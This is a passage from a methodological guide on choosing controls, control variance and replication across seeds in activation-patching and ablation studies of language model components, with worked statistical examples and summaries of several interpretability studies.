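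A target that beats the control mean has an above-average effect, as do roughly half the layers in any model. That is enough to claim that layer 12, for example, matters more than a typical layer. To claim that this behaviour depends on layer 12 in particular, a researcher needs to show that layer 12 beats the strongest control, which means its effect is larger than that of every alternative they tried.

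### When no layer is special

Suppose the target and the controls all have the same true effect, so that only luck with the prompts separates their scores. A target chosen in advance then beats the control mean about half the time, however many controls there are. Beating every control is harder. With m controls there are m + 1 scores, and each is equally likely to be the highest, so:

chance that a fixed target beats all m controls = 1 / (m + 1)

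If the researcher instead tries k candidate layers and keeps the best, the target wins whenever the highest of all k + m scores belongs to a candidate:

chance that the best of k candidates beats all m controls = k / (k + m)

| All true effects equal | Beats the control mean | Beats every control |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed layer, 10 controls | 50% | 9% |
| One fixed layer, 19 controls | 50% | 5% |
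| Best of 10 layers, 10 controls | over 99% | 50% |
| Best of 10 layers, 190 controls | over 99% | 5% |

The figures in the middle column assume independent, normally distributed errors. With ten candidates and ten controls, the best candidate is almost certain to beat the control mean and has a 50 per cent chance of beating the strongest control, even when no layer really differs from any other. Reducing the chance of beating the strongest control to 5 per cent takes 190 controls. Testing the chosen layer on new prompts usually takes less compute, because the layer is then fixed in advance and 19 controls are enough to reach the same 5 per cent. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) likewise selects attention heads on one part of the data and compares them with matched controls on another.

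It's a mistake to use the losing layers of a sweep as controls and score them on the sweep's prompts. The best layer was chosen because it beat them on those prompts, so it will always pass the comparison.

### The objection that more controls raise the bar

A fair objection to using the strongest control as the pass mark is that running more controls makes the test harder, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to rise as their number grows. A researcher with a weak result could pass by running fewer controls.

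In the last section's example, one layer has a true recovery of 0.20, the others have 0.10, and each measured score has a standard error of 0.08.

| Chance that the target wins | 4 controls | 31 controls |
|---|---|---|
| Against the mean, no real difference | 50% | 50% |
| Against the mean, true recovery twice as high | 87% | 89% |
| Against the strongest, no real difference | 20% | 3% |
| Against the strongest, true recovery twice as high | 57% | 24% |

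Beating all 31 controls is good evidence for a layer, because it rarely happens by luck. Failing to beat them all is weak evidence against it, since even a layer with twice the controls' true effect fails about three times in four. A layer that is better than the controls nearly always beats their mean, but so do half of the layers that are no better.

The usual reply is to report where the target ranks among the controls, with a p-value. The dead salmon paper calculates this p-value for random networks as (1 + the number of controls that score at least as high as the target) / (1 + the total number of controls). In Run B, one control scored higher than the target. If there were 20 controls, p is 2/21, or about 0.10. If there were three, p is 0.50, and we learn almost nothing from the comparison.

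Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied this formula to a model that answers questions about images. They tested 12 sets of 100 attention heads, each selected by a different version of a score for attention to the relevant part of an image. In one test they forced the heads to attend to a chosen region and measured how far the answer followed. Nine of the 12 sets steered the answer better than the average of 20 random sets from the same layers. But for every one of the 12, at least two of the 20 random sets did at least as well, so no p-value was below 0.14. A paper that reported only the control means could have presented those nine sets as successes.

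In their other test, Kadir and Sonntag stopped the heads from attending to the image and measured the damage to the answer. Random sets did almost no damage and hardly differed from one another. Two of the selected sets did more damage than any of the 250 random sets, by 17 to 19 standard deviations. When the controls vary this little, comparing against their mean or their maximum gives the same verdict.

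With 20 controls, even a set that beats them all gets a p-value of 0.048, which is not significant after correcting for testing 12 sets. With 250 controls, the lowest possible p-value is 0.004, and multiplying it by 12 gives 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The control mean is a reasonable comparison for a claim about many targets at once. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) studied the neurons in a code model that respond to Python constructs such as the `for` loop. Wilam switched off the neurons most associated with each of 16 constructs and measured how much worse the model predicted the code there. At the end of the model's main training, 14 of the 16 constructs showed more damage than the average from 200 random sets of neurons. If the chosen neurons mattered no more than random ones, each construct would beat the average about half the time, and 14 or more would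 do so only about once in 500 tries. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons usually matter more than random ones. It doesn't show, for any single construct, that no random set does as much damage, and Wilam notes that the damage from random sets is long-tailed.

### Four sources in Tai's audit

Random sets of heads are interchangeable, but many patching studies use a few different kinds of control. Tai chose a layer using separate problems, then patched it with four kinds of state: the clean run's state on the same problem, a random vector with a matching standard deviation, a vector of zeros, and the clean run's state at a different layer. The table gives the share of 100 problems on which the patch restored the right answer. Tai doesn't combine the controls, so the last three rows are calculated from the reported figures.

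| Source of the inserted state | Llama, puzzle | Llama, few-shot | Qwen, puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run, same layer | 45% | 70% | 40% |
| Random vector | 42.3% | 52% | 42% |
| Zeros | 31% | 52% | 20% |
| Clean run, other layer | 50% | 12% | 25% |
| Control mean | 41.1% | 38.7% | 29.0% |
| Margin over the control mean | 3.9 points | 31.3 points | 11.0 points |
| Margin over the strongest control | −5 points | 18 points | −2 points |

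In both puzzle conditions, the clean state does better than the control mean but worse than the strongest control. In the Qwen condition, it beats the mean by 11 points, but random noise does slightly better than the clean state.

The control mean also depends on which controls go into it. In the Llama few-shot condition, the state from another layer recovered only 12 per cent, which lowered the mean. Without that control, the margin over the mean would fall from 31 points to 18. Adding a weak control always makes the mean easier to beat, but it does not change the strongest control's score.

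Averaging these controls isn't very meaningful, because each tests something different. If a random vector does as well as the clean state, the patch probably works by removing the misleading state rather than by supplying the right content. Patching in zeros tests whether erasing the state is enough. Patching in a state from another layer tests whether the content has to come from this layer. Tai suggests that this last control did well in the Llama puzzle condition because nearby layers carry much of the same information. If so, its result counts against the claim that this layer is special, but not against the claim that the clean run's content matters. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids averaging by requiring its patch to beat two controls separately, one with shuffled tokens in the source prompt and one with random heads outside the circuit.

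Tai compared the sources on the same problems, which gives an interval for each difference. In the Llama puzzle condition, the clean state led random vectors by 2.7 points (−6.7 to 12.0) and zeros by 14 points (3 to 25). It trailed the other layer by 5 points, with an interval from 16 points behind to 6 ahead. Only the lead over zeros is clear, so the clean state didn't clearly lose to any control.

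Tai labels both puzzle conditions "identity-light", meaning that the clean state has no large advantage over a random one. Tai set the threshold for "large" at 25 points in advance, which is a wide margin when the clean state recovers only 45 per cent. With a threshold of 10 points, the Llama result would be unresolved. Other evidence supports the label for Qwen. A clean state from a different problem restored 43 per cent of 30 answers, against 60 per cent with the problem's own state. The 60 per cent is probably too high, because it comes from the sweep that selected the layer. Much of the recovery evidently doesn't need information about the particular problem.

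The clean state beat every control only in the Llama few-shot condition. It led random vectors by 18 points (8 to 28), but Tai used only one seed for them and calls the result a "single-seed candidate" because another seed could weaken it. That caution may be a little stronger than necessary. Zeros also recovered 52 per cent, and a vector of zeros has no seed, so the 18-point lead over zeros doesn't depend on the choice of seed. By a conservative formula in Tai's paper, determining whether the advantage reaches 25 points would take over 1,000 problems.

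The random seed mattered in the small Qwen few-shot condition. The clean state restored 10 of 22 answers, while random vectors restored between 8 and 11 depending on the seed. A single-seed comparison could therefore have put the clean state anywhere from 9 percentage points ahead to nearly 5 behind.

### How much one control draw can vary

Xu measured this variation for ablation. In the example from the first section, removing one random set of heads from Pythia 1B raised its accuracy on a copying task from about 4 to 36 per cent. Xu drew eight more random sets for that model and for two others, each with as many heads in each layer as the circuit under test.

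| Accuracy on the copying task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 4.05% | 1.00% | 4.80% |
| Circuit removed | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Original random set removed | 36.05% | 0.90% | 6.55% |
| Mean of eight new random sets | 8.02% | 1.12% | 6.73% |
| Range of the new sets | 0.65–28.30% | 0.75–1.95% | 3.85–15.60% |

The claim is that removing the circuit lowers accuracy, so the strongest control is the random set whose removal gives the lowest score. Removing the circuit lowers accuracy more than removing that set in all three models, though by only 0.65 points in Pythia 1B. The margin over the control mean is much less stable. In Pythia 1B, it would be 36 points with the original draw alone, but it is 8 points with the eight new draws. The original draw happened to make the circuit look far more special than it is.

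Xu advises that one draw is adequate when the control's effect is small and one-sided, as in OLMo 1B, and that a large effect or one in an unexpected direction calls for at least five. This is sensible as a minimum, but you can't tell from a single draw whether it is typical. In an earlier test of a smaller circuit in Pythia 1B, the random control scored 4.40 per cent, close to the 4.05 per cent with nothing removed. One draw would have been enough under Xu's rule, yet larger random sets in the same model scored anywhere from 0.65 to 36 per cent. In the matching test on OLMoE, the single control lowered accuracy from 4.80 to 1.30 per cent, which is most of the drop caused by removing the circuit itself. That effect is not small, and a few more draws would have helped there too.

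Five control draws show roughly how much controls vary, but they are too few to make the target's rank convincing, because a target no better than its controls would beat all five one time in six.

In Kadir and Sonntag's steering test, single random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, while the selected sets scored from −0.30 to 0.17. Two earlier studies of such heads had each used one random set as the baseline. With a range that wide, the same selected heads could look excellent or useless depending on which random set they were compared with.

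The source of the patch can also vary. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) takes the inserted states from randomly assigned donor prompts and repeats the analysis with four assignments. The number of statistically significant components, out of 42, was 21, 19, 15 and 23 across the four assignments, but only 14 components were significant in all of them. Another 12 were significant in some assignments but not others, and ten of these were single attention heads with tiny effects. Results for whole blocks were stable, which is reassuring for layer-level patching.

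### Keeping or replacing the first run's strongest control

A researcher who repeats an experiment has to decide which control the target must beat the second time. Suppose the strongest control in Run A was layer 20, with a recovery of 0.30. In Run B, layer 20 might score 0.18 while layer 9 scores 0.24. The target's 0.21 would then be 0.03 above layer 20 but 0.03 below layer 9.

Keeping layer 20 as the control in Run B gives a clean comparison between two layers the researcher named in advance, but it is a much easier test. If no layer is special, the target beats one fixed control half the time, however many controls layer 20 had to beat to be chosen. Layer 20's score in Run A was probably also inflated, for the same reason a winning target's score is, so it should fall on average in Run B. Choosing the strongest control again in Run B repeats the original test, with the same chance of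 passing by luck, so it is the right choice if the claim is still that no tested alternative does as well.

When the controls are specific layers, it is simplest to rerun them all and report every score, including that of the strongest control from Run A. The researcher should choose the deciding comparison before Run B, because afterwards it is tempting to pick one that the target passed.

A second run needs newly drawn random controls, because reusing the first set would carry over its peculiarities. An extreme control from the first run is still worth keeping alongside the new ones. Xu tested each set of heads on 2,000 sequences, so the 36.05 per cent in Pythia 1B has a sampling error of only about one percentage point. New sequences of the same kind would almost certainly give a similar figure, so it reflects that set of heads rather than luck with the prompts.

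### Controls that are too easy to beat

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* reports both the mean and the highest control, and the two agree completely. The study gives familiar words temporary meanings, such as stating that in a game "small" means "big". The usual meaning interferes, so the model prefers the new answer less strongly than when a neutral word replaces "small". The patch copies states from the neutral prompt at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the word's later appearance in the question. The 50 controls per model copy the states at the same positions from a different item chosen at random.

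| Recovery | All three positions | Best two positions | Control mean | Highest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.99 | 0.89 | −4.16 | −3.35 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruct | 0.92 | 0.59 | −0.66 | −0.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 0.69 | −0.58 | −0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruct | 1.04 | 0.68 | −2.27 | −1.33 |
| OLMo-1B | 1.06 | 0.87 | −1.16 | −0.87 |

Even the best of 50 controls did worse than no patch. This is strong evidence that the states have to come from the right item, but these controls are easy to beat. States from another item usually carry a different answer, and they lowered the right answer's logit by 7.6 to 16.3 in the five models. The study acknowledges that separating the link between word and meaning from the identity of the answer would require donors with the same answer. Each control score is also an average over up to 32 items, which keeps the 50 scores close together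 and their maximum low.

The strongest control patched only the defined word and its later appearance, and recovered between 0.59 and 0.89. The three-position patch leads it by 0.11 to 0.36, compared with at least 1.3 over the highest random control. On held-out items, the lead over the best pair was positive in 83 to 100 per cent of random splits, but in the two instruction-tuned models the interval included zero. This smaller margin is the relevant one for a claim that all three positions matter.

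Very weak controls also make ratios unreliable. In the test by Kadu and colleagues, the median contrast for the published circuit was about 50 times that of the control heads. But they reported no ratio, because rounding noise hid most of the control contrasts, leaving the denominator largely unknown. A difference in logits would be safer, since it hardly changes when the control is 0.0002 instead of 0.0001.

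### When every layer recovers the answer

A strong control sometimes indicates a problem with the experiment itself. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) appended a right or a wrong one-token answer to each of 300 questions. The patch copied the state entering one layer from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run. In StableLM-2 1.6B, average recovery was about 1 or higher at every layer, including the first. It averaged 1.38 on the "control" questions, which are straightforward questions, not control patches.

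Some layer in such a sweep always beats the average, so this result could have passed a comparison with the control mean. It would have failed a comparison with the strongest control, because the first layer did about as well as any other. Marín traced the problem to the code. StableLM-2 stores its layers under a different name, and at every layer the patch was inserting states from near the end of the network. Marín excluded the model from the causal analysis.

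A correct patch can also produce high recovery at every layer. Marín's paired runs differ only in their last token, and no earlier position can read that token. If the patch copies the whole state at that position, everything computed after it should match the right-answer run, so recovery should be exactly 1 at every layer. An average of 1.38 is therefore a sign of a fault, though a uniform recovery of 1 would not have been. By the same reasoning, the averages near zero in LLaMA-2 13B, which Marín treats as a valid null result, are also puzzling and worth rechecking.

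A study can check for such faults by including patches whose results are known beforehand. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (Labiosa, Buff and colleagues, 2026) patched clean states into runs whose prompts contained typos and similar errors. Patching all layers at once should restore nearly every lost answer, so the paper counted a model's layer results as confirmed only if this patch restored at least 80 per cent of them. Phi-3.5 passed with 100 per cent and Llama-3-8B with 90 per cent, but Gemma-2-9B, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B fell short.

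Another control was to patch in random noise, which should restore very little. In Qwen2.5-14B, which passed the all-layer check with 85 per cent, noise restored 20.5 per cent of the answers. Clean states restored 73.1 per cent in the first third of the layers and 42.3 per cent in the last third. If noise works equally well at any depth, it could account for nearly half of the recovery in the late layers, but less than a third in the early ones.

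## What happens to patching effects when the model is trained again

Retraining a model with a new seed usually produces one that predicts text about as well. But training rewards only the predictions, not where the model computes them, so the new model may do the same job in a different layer or attention head. This matters for claims about a kind of model, but not for an audit of one deployed model.

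### How a function can move

The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. A layer sums its heads' outputs, so swapping all the weights of head 1 with those of head 5 leaves the model's outputs unchanged. As Trott points out, we therefore have no reason to expect head 1 to do the same thing in two separately trained copies of a model. Layers run in a fixed order, but many steps can happen in more than one layer. If a head in layer 6 uses information about the previous word, an earlier head can supply it in layer 3 or layer 4.

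Something like this happens in the smallest Pythia model, which has six layers with four heads each. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott studied how the model distinguishes the meanings of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They looked for the head that attends most strongly from the noun to the word that clarifies its meaning. Across nine training seeds, that head was in layer 3 in about half of the copies and layer 4 in the others. Its attention to that word rose most at almost the same time in every copy, between training steps 1,000 and 2,000.

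Suppose that patching the layer-3 head recovers 0.42 in copies that use layer 3, and nothing in copies that use layer 4. The average over many copies would be about 0.21, which describes neither group. A researcher with two copies would see the effect replicate or vanish depending on which two they had. (These recoveries are invented. Rivière and Trott removed heads only in the original copy, so their comparison of seeds is about attention and not about causal effects.)

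Layer patching results are more likely than head patching results to replicate after retraining, because a layer's output includes what earlier layers added at that token. If the retrained model does the step in layer 2 instead of layer 3, patching the output of layer 3 still transfers the result, provided later layers still read it from that position. If the step moves to layer 4, the layer 3 patch fails because layer 4 computes the step from corrupted input. Patching one specific head in layer 3 fails in both cases.

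A function can even move between heads within one training run. In the original copy, removing one head in layer 3 did more damage early in training, and removing its neighbour did more damage later. Two checkpoints with the same seed could therefore give different patching results.

### Matching heads between copies

To test the same function in a retrained model, a researcher first has to find it. Each copy must supply its own clean states, since the directions inside one copy's vectors have no fixed meaning in another's. Attention patterns are easier to compare, because both copies can read the same prompts. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, matched heads in four steps:

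1. Run the same 100 prompts through two copies and save each head's attention pattern, the table of how much every token attends to every earlier one.
2. Take one head in the first copy and compute its cosine similarity with each head in the same layer of the second copy, averaged over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest of these averages.
4. Repeat with the other copies and average the results. This is the head's stability score.

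Bali and colleagues applied this to 26 small architectures. They trained most of them 50 times and the largest, which have 12 layers, five times. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. Scores dipped similarly in the middle layers of other deep models. When heads were allowed to match across layers, most of the best matches were still in the same layer, but many middle-layer heads matched a head in a neighbouring layer.

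The dip may partly reflect how distinctive the middle heads are. Each head is scored by its best match among several candidates, and two heads may share the same match. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble one another, so almost any head there has a good match. A distinctive middle head has fewer similar heads to match, so it can score lower even if training has changed it no more than the others. Scores also fell as prompts grew longer, so layer 5's score of 0.70 depends partly on prompt length.

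Heads in the deeper models matched better across training runs with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks weights as it trains, than with plain Adam. Prediction quality hardly changed.

Bali and colleagues also found that the running sum passed from layer to layer, which is close to what a layer-level patch replaces, was more similar between copies than the individual heads were. This is encouraging for layer-level patching, but their similarity index compares the overall geometry of the states and doesn't measure the effects of patching them.

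### Two seeds of the same design

Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, patched both copies of several models trained twice. In an ordinary transformer, the vector at each position has two jobs: it stores context for later tokens and it predicts the next one. Kim gave the jobs to separate stacks of layers, a state tower and a prediction tower. In the Two-tower design, each prediction layer reads the state layer at the same depth. In the Sequential design, every prediction layer reads the final state. A "6+6" model has six layers in each tower. The two copies of each of these models were almost equally good, with final losses that differed by at most 0.003 nats per token. (A nat is a unit of prediction error.)

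The behaviour under test was copying from context. If "A B" occurred earlier and A comes up again, the model should predict B. This requires one head to record at B's position that the preceding token was A, and another to search for that record. In these models, the record has to be in the state tower because prediction heads can read only from there.

Each prompt contained a 256-token segment twice. Kim corrupted the first occurrence by swapping two tokens, so that the token that had preceded the right answer now preceded a distractor. Kim then restored the clean output of one state head at the answer's position and measured how much of the logit difference between the answer and the distractor this recovered across 96 examples. As a control, Kim inserted the same head's output from another example.

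These are single-head patches, so they are not direct evidence about whole layers. In each copy, Kim picked the state head that attended most strongly to the previous token, rather than using a fixed head number. This choice didn't depend on patching scores, so it shouldn't have inflated the recoveries the way picking the best layer from a sweep does.

| Recovery from one head | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Larger divided by smaller | Random source, seeds 1 and 2 |
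|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential 6+6 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 2.2 | 0.00, −0.04 |
| Sequential 12+12 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 1.0 | −0.05, −0.08 |
| Two-tower 6+6 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 2.6 | −0.02, −0.10 |
| Two-tower 12+12 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 3.7 | 0.00, −0.02 |
| Ordinary transformer | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1.9 | −0.04, −0.01 |

Patching the head recovered between 0.23 and 0.50 in both seeds of the Sequential models and in one seed of each Two-tower model. The other Two-tower seeds gave 0.09 and 0.10, at the edge of the −0.10 to 0.10 range that random sources produced. A researcher with only seed 1 would have concluded that a single head matters in the smaller Two-tower model but hardly at all in the larger one, and with only seed 2 would have concluded the opposite. Kim therefore doesn't rank the designs by recovery.

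In Two-tower 6+6, Two-tower 12+12 and Sequential 6+6, the head with the more focused attention recovered less, so the weak results did not come from picking heads with the wrong attention pattern. In Two-tower 6+6, the head chosen in seed 2 put practically all of its attention on the previous token, compared with 79 per cent in seed 1, yet it recovered less than half as much. Three pairs of heads are too few to establish a trend, but they show that matching heads by attention doesn't guarantee similar patching effects.

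More likely, some copies spread the work over more components. In seed 1 of Two-tower 12+12, where one head recovered 0.10, Kim also patched what the heads contribute to the keys, the part of the state that prediction heads search. Restoring this contribution for three previous-token heads recovered 25 per cent, and restoring it for all the heads recovered 77 per cent. In the other weak case, seed 2 of Two-tower 6+6, tracing the signal showed that its largest source was an MLP, not an attention head. Both copies could evidently keep the record without any single head holding most of it.

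Some of the variation may come from the choice of examples rather than from training. For designs trained only once, Kim reports a bootstrap interval over the examples, and several are very wide. A Sequential model with nine state layers and three prediction layers had a recovery of 0.38, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.86. The models with two seeds have no such intervals. If theirs were as wide, the choice of 96 examples could account for the whole difference between 0.50 and 0.23. Running a few thousand examples on each copy would take much less compute than training a third copy and would remove most of this doubt.

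### The 1.5-times rule

Kim counts the size of an effect as replicated if the effects in both seeds have the same sign and the larger is at most 1.5 times the smaller. Sequential 12+12 is the only row in the table that passes. The invented Runs A and B, with recoveries of 0.42 and 0.21, would agree on sign but fail on size.

A fixed rule prevents authors from deciding afterwards what counts as close, but two seeds can't test stability very well. If an effect is normally distributed across trained copies, with a standard deviation of a quarter of its mean, two copies would fail the rule about 27 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation were half the mean, they would still pass about 42 per cent of the time. The close agreement between 0.35 and 0.34 is therefore weak evidence that a third copy would score about the same.

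Kim used the rule to sort the interventions and other measurements into three groups. The main entries are:

| Outcome across two seeds | Results |
|---|---|
| Same sign, similar size | The cost of letting prediction read only the nearest 64 positions; the cost of removing layer 1; what simple classifiers can read from each tower; the cost of removing three previous-token heads in Sequential 12+12 |
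| Same sign, different size | The cost of removing the top state layer in Sequential 12+12; several of the single-head patches |
| Not replicated | Outside Sequential 12+12, the finding that removing previous-token heads harms copying more than removing control heads does |

The effect differed most between seeds at the top state layer. Removing that layer's contribution in Sequential 12+12 raised the loss by 2.26 nats per token in one seed and by 0.56 in the other. The typical probability of the right token fell to about a tenth of its earlier value in the first seed and to a little over half in the second. Yet with nothing removed, the two seeds' losses differed by only 0.001.

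The method of removal doesn't explain the gap. Replacing the layer's contribution with its average, instead of zero, worsened performance by 2.38 in one seed and 0.71 in the other. In a larger Sequential model, removing the top state layer worsened it by 0.47 and 0.11, again about a fourfold difference. The comparison between designs is more stable. With the averaging method, removing the top state layer of Two-tower 12+12 worsened performance by only 0.08 and 0.09, so both Sequential copies depended on theirs much more. Kim therefore treats the sizes of the removal and patching effects as evidence of direction only.

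Larger pieces of a model don't always give steadier results than single heads. The top state layer is a whole layer, yet its importance varied more than that of any head in the patching table. All of these models were also trained with AdamW, which made heads easier to match in the study by Bali and colleagues but didn't prevent large differences here.

### Retraining two word vectors

Patching results are steadier when most of the model stays fixed. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) taught a pair of invented nouns, one singular and one plural, to two Qwen models that read both text and images. The models learned some versions of the words from sentences that showed their number ("The [wug] runs"), and others from pictures of one or two creatures, with captions that were identical apart from the new word. Training changed only the vectors for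 the two new words.

Studdiford and Misra had already located the model's mechanisms for subject-verb agreement with real nouns. They then tested whether the same interventions worked on the new nouns, for example by switching the model's preference from "is" to "are". Two of their four methods insert state from another run. One swaps a single fitted direction in a layer, and the other uses gradients to choose individual MLP activations and then patches them. The remaining two methods add a fixed vector to the state.

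In the smaller model, repeating the analysis on four more pairs of trained word vectors, each from a different random start, gave results mostly consistent with those from the first pair. The exception was that patching individual activations worked less well for words learned from pictures than for words learned from text when another noun stood between the subject and verb. In the original analysis, the two kinds of word had behaved alike.

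This is good evidence that the effects didn't depend on one lucky pair of vectors. But the model's weights were frozen, so the mechanism for agreement could not move to another layer. Training only fit the new words' vectors to that existing mechanism. Training five pairs of vectors in a frozen model is therefore a much narrower test than training five models, even though a paper could describe both as "five training seeds".

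### Function, depth and exact component

Whether a patching result replicates after retraining depends on what the original and retrained models are supposed to share. Trott proposes five ways two models might have the same mechanism, and tests two of them on heads that attend to the previous token. The tests used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

| Kind of correspondence | What the copies would share | Result for previous-token heads |
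|---|---|---|
| Function | A head that does the job | The starting point for the comparison |
| Position | Its layer or relative depth | Varied by seed and size |
| Development | When it forms in training | Very similar |
| Relation | How it interacts with other components | Not tested |
| Configuration | The region of weight space it occupies | Not tested |

Previous-token heads formed at a similar point in training across all seeds and sizes, after roughly two billion tokens. A curve based only on the training step explained 95 per cent of the variance in the strongest previous-token attention. The saved checkpoints around that time are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so smaller differences in timing could go unnoticed. The heads' position varied much more. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 or layer 4. Across sizes, previous-token attention showed some sign of a peak in the middle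 layers and was generally weaker in later layers.

Relative depth is more useful than timing to someone who patches finished models. Layers 3 and 4 of a six-layer model are both near the middle, so "a middle layer" would be right for every copy, while "layer 3" would be right for only half. Bali and colleagues' results support this, because heads without a match in their own layer usually had one in a nearby layer. Heads from many architectures also grouped by relative depth when plotted together. A replication on a retrained model should therefore sweep neighbouring layers, then test the chosen layer on new prompts, as in the original.

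Relations between components may be even more stable, because some mechanisms require them. A head that searches for a record of the previous token can't work unless an earlier step has written one. In an ordinary transformer, the order of these two steps is therefore fixed, but their layers can vary. In Kim's models, the architecture also fixes which tower holds the record, so finding it there in both seeds isn't surprising.

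Function is the least demanding description of a circuit and the most likely to still hold after retraining. Trott regards matching function as the minimum for saying that two models share a circuit. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Curt Tigges and colleagues, which followed circuits through training and across model sizes and found that the overall mechanism stayed consistent while its components changed. They add that in some settings, copies that perform equally well on ordinary inputs use different mechanisms and behave differently on unusual inputs. Previous-token heads are also an easy case. Trott chose them because they are simple and useful to almost any language model.

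A functional description can also be so loose that some component in every copy meets it. The smallest Pythia model has 24 heads and the 410-million-parameter model has 384, so the highest-scoring head on a vague test will often look convincing. One head in *Start Making Sense(s)* seemed to attend to the word that clarifies a noun's meaning, but it was tracking the preceding token. When the phrase became "friendly sort of lamb", it attended mainly to "of". A search for "meaning-clarifying heads" in retrained copies could have found a similar head every time. Researchers need a test that this kind of head would fail, and they need to choose it before looking at the new copy.

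## What a failed replication shows and which claims survive it

A second run of a patching experiment can turn out in at least four ways: the target layer's effect may stay about the same size, shrink but keep its sign, fall to the level of the controls, or change sign. *A Brief Guide to Evaluate Replications* (LeBel, Cheung and colleagues, 2019) recommends a more nuanced judgment than success or failure.

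How strongly a second result contradicts the first depends on the error in both. Suppose, as in the earlier worked case of one seed and 100 prompts, that each run has a standard error of 0.112 and the difference between two runs has one of 0.158. In the invented Run A, the target layer recovered 0.42. Here are four possible second scores:

| Second run (invented) | Target's recovery | Fall from 0.42, in standard errors |
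|---|---|---|
| About the same size | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| Same sign but smaller (Run B) | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| Equal to Run B's control mean | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| Reversed | −0.15 | 3.6 |

Only the reversed score clearly differs from Run A by the usual standard of about two standard errors. Even a target that did no better than the average control would not meet that standard. If the true recovery were 0.42, about one run in 10,000 would give a negative score. If it were 0.10, nearly one in five would. A reversal is therefore strong evidence against a large effect but not against a small one.

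A single replication can show more than one of these results. In Run B, the target layer's effect halved and was too close to the controls to tell apart from them. Its margin over the strongest control changed sign, from 0.12 to −0.03, although its recovery stayed positive.

Which claims a failed replication can count against depends on what the new seed changed. Run B must have changed more than the controls, because new controls alone would have left the target's score at 0.42, and it fell to 0.21. If Run B drew new prompts, the result is relevant to claims about prompts of that kind. A retrained model would make it relevant only to claims about the training procedure.

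Results can also conflict because the experiments measured different things. *A Toy Model of Universality* and a 2024 study by Stander and colleagues gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a third study that found both partly correct, but not comparable because their methods differed. A researcher who changes both the metric and the seed can't tell whether the seed caused a different result.

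### Significant once but not twice

The effect fell from 0.42 in Run A to 0.21 in Run B, a drop of only 1.3 standard errors of the difference (p = 0.19). Run A's effect is 3.8 standard errors above zero (p = 0.0002) and Run B's is only 1.9 above (p = 0.06), but these tests compare each effect with zero, not with the other. They therefore don't show that the effect was present in Run A and gone in Run B.

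The statistician Andrew Gelman (2016) gives a more extreme case in *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses*. Two experiments with equal standard errors have p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, so one looks like strong evidence and the other like none. Their results are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. They differ by 1.5, and the standard error of that difference is 1.4 in the same units.

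The replication handbook of FORRT, a community that promotes open research, lists several ways to compare a second result with the first. Three of them give these answers for Run B:

| Question | Relevant range | Answer for 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it inside Run A's 95% confidence interval? | 0.20 to 0.64 | Yes, barely |
| Is it inside the 95% prediction interval for a second run? | 0.11 to 0.73 | Yes |
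| Does it rule out effects that Run A had a 33% chance of detecting? | Only a score below −0.01 would | No |

The confidence interval is the strictest test for a second run because it accounts for error in Run A but not in Run B. Even if nothing had changed, a second run with the same standard error would fall outside it about 17 per cent of the time. The prediction interval accounts for error in both runs.

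The question about detection is whether Run A was informative. If the true effect had been 0.17, Run A would have produced a significant result only a third of the time. When a replication can rule out effects of that size, FORRT suggests treating the original as uninformative.

Passing these tests doesn't show that the runs agree. Run B's 95% interval is −0.01 to 0.43, so it is compatible with no effect and, just barely, with one as large as the original. An imprecise first run is hard to contradict, but that weakness doesn't support its result.

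### What two seeds can estimate

The error of 0.112 was an assumption. A researcher with only two runs has to estimate the error from those runs, and an estimate from two values is very imprecise.

The margins over the control mean are 0.30 and 0.07, with an average of 0.185 and a standard deviation of 0.163. The standard error of the average is therefore 0.163/√2 = 0.115. For a large sample, the 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors either way. Two values give a poor estimate of the spread, so the *t* distribution requires 12.7 standard errors instead. The interval is 0.185 ± 1.46, or from −1.28 to 1.65. No effect and full restoration are only 1 apart on this scale, so the interval excludes almost nothing.

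More seeds help quickly at first. If they had the same standard deviation of 0.163, the intervals would be:

| Seeds | 95% interval, either side of the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.12 |

An average margin of 0.185 would be distinguishable from zero with six seeds.

Two seeds can also give similar results by luck, which makes the interval narrow. In the one design where Kim's two trained copies closely agreed, with recoveries of 0.35 and 0.34, the same formula gives an interval of about ±0.06. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value 95 per cent of the time overall, but narrow ones miss it more often than wide ones.

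Getting a good estimate of the error from earlier experiments helps far more than running a second seed. If the researcher knew that each run had an error of 0.112, the two target scores would give an average recovery of 0.315 ± 0.155, which clearly excludes zero.

### Leaving out the run that chose the layer

Averaging the two runs is fair only if the researcher chose the layer before running either. If the researcher picked the layer using the sweep in Run A, that run's 0.42 is probably too high, and the average includes half of the excess.

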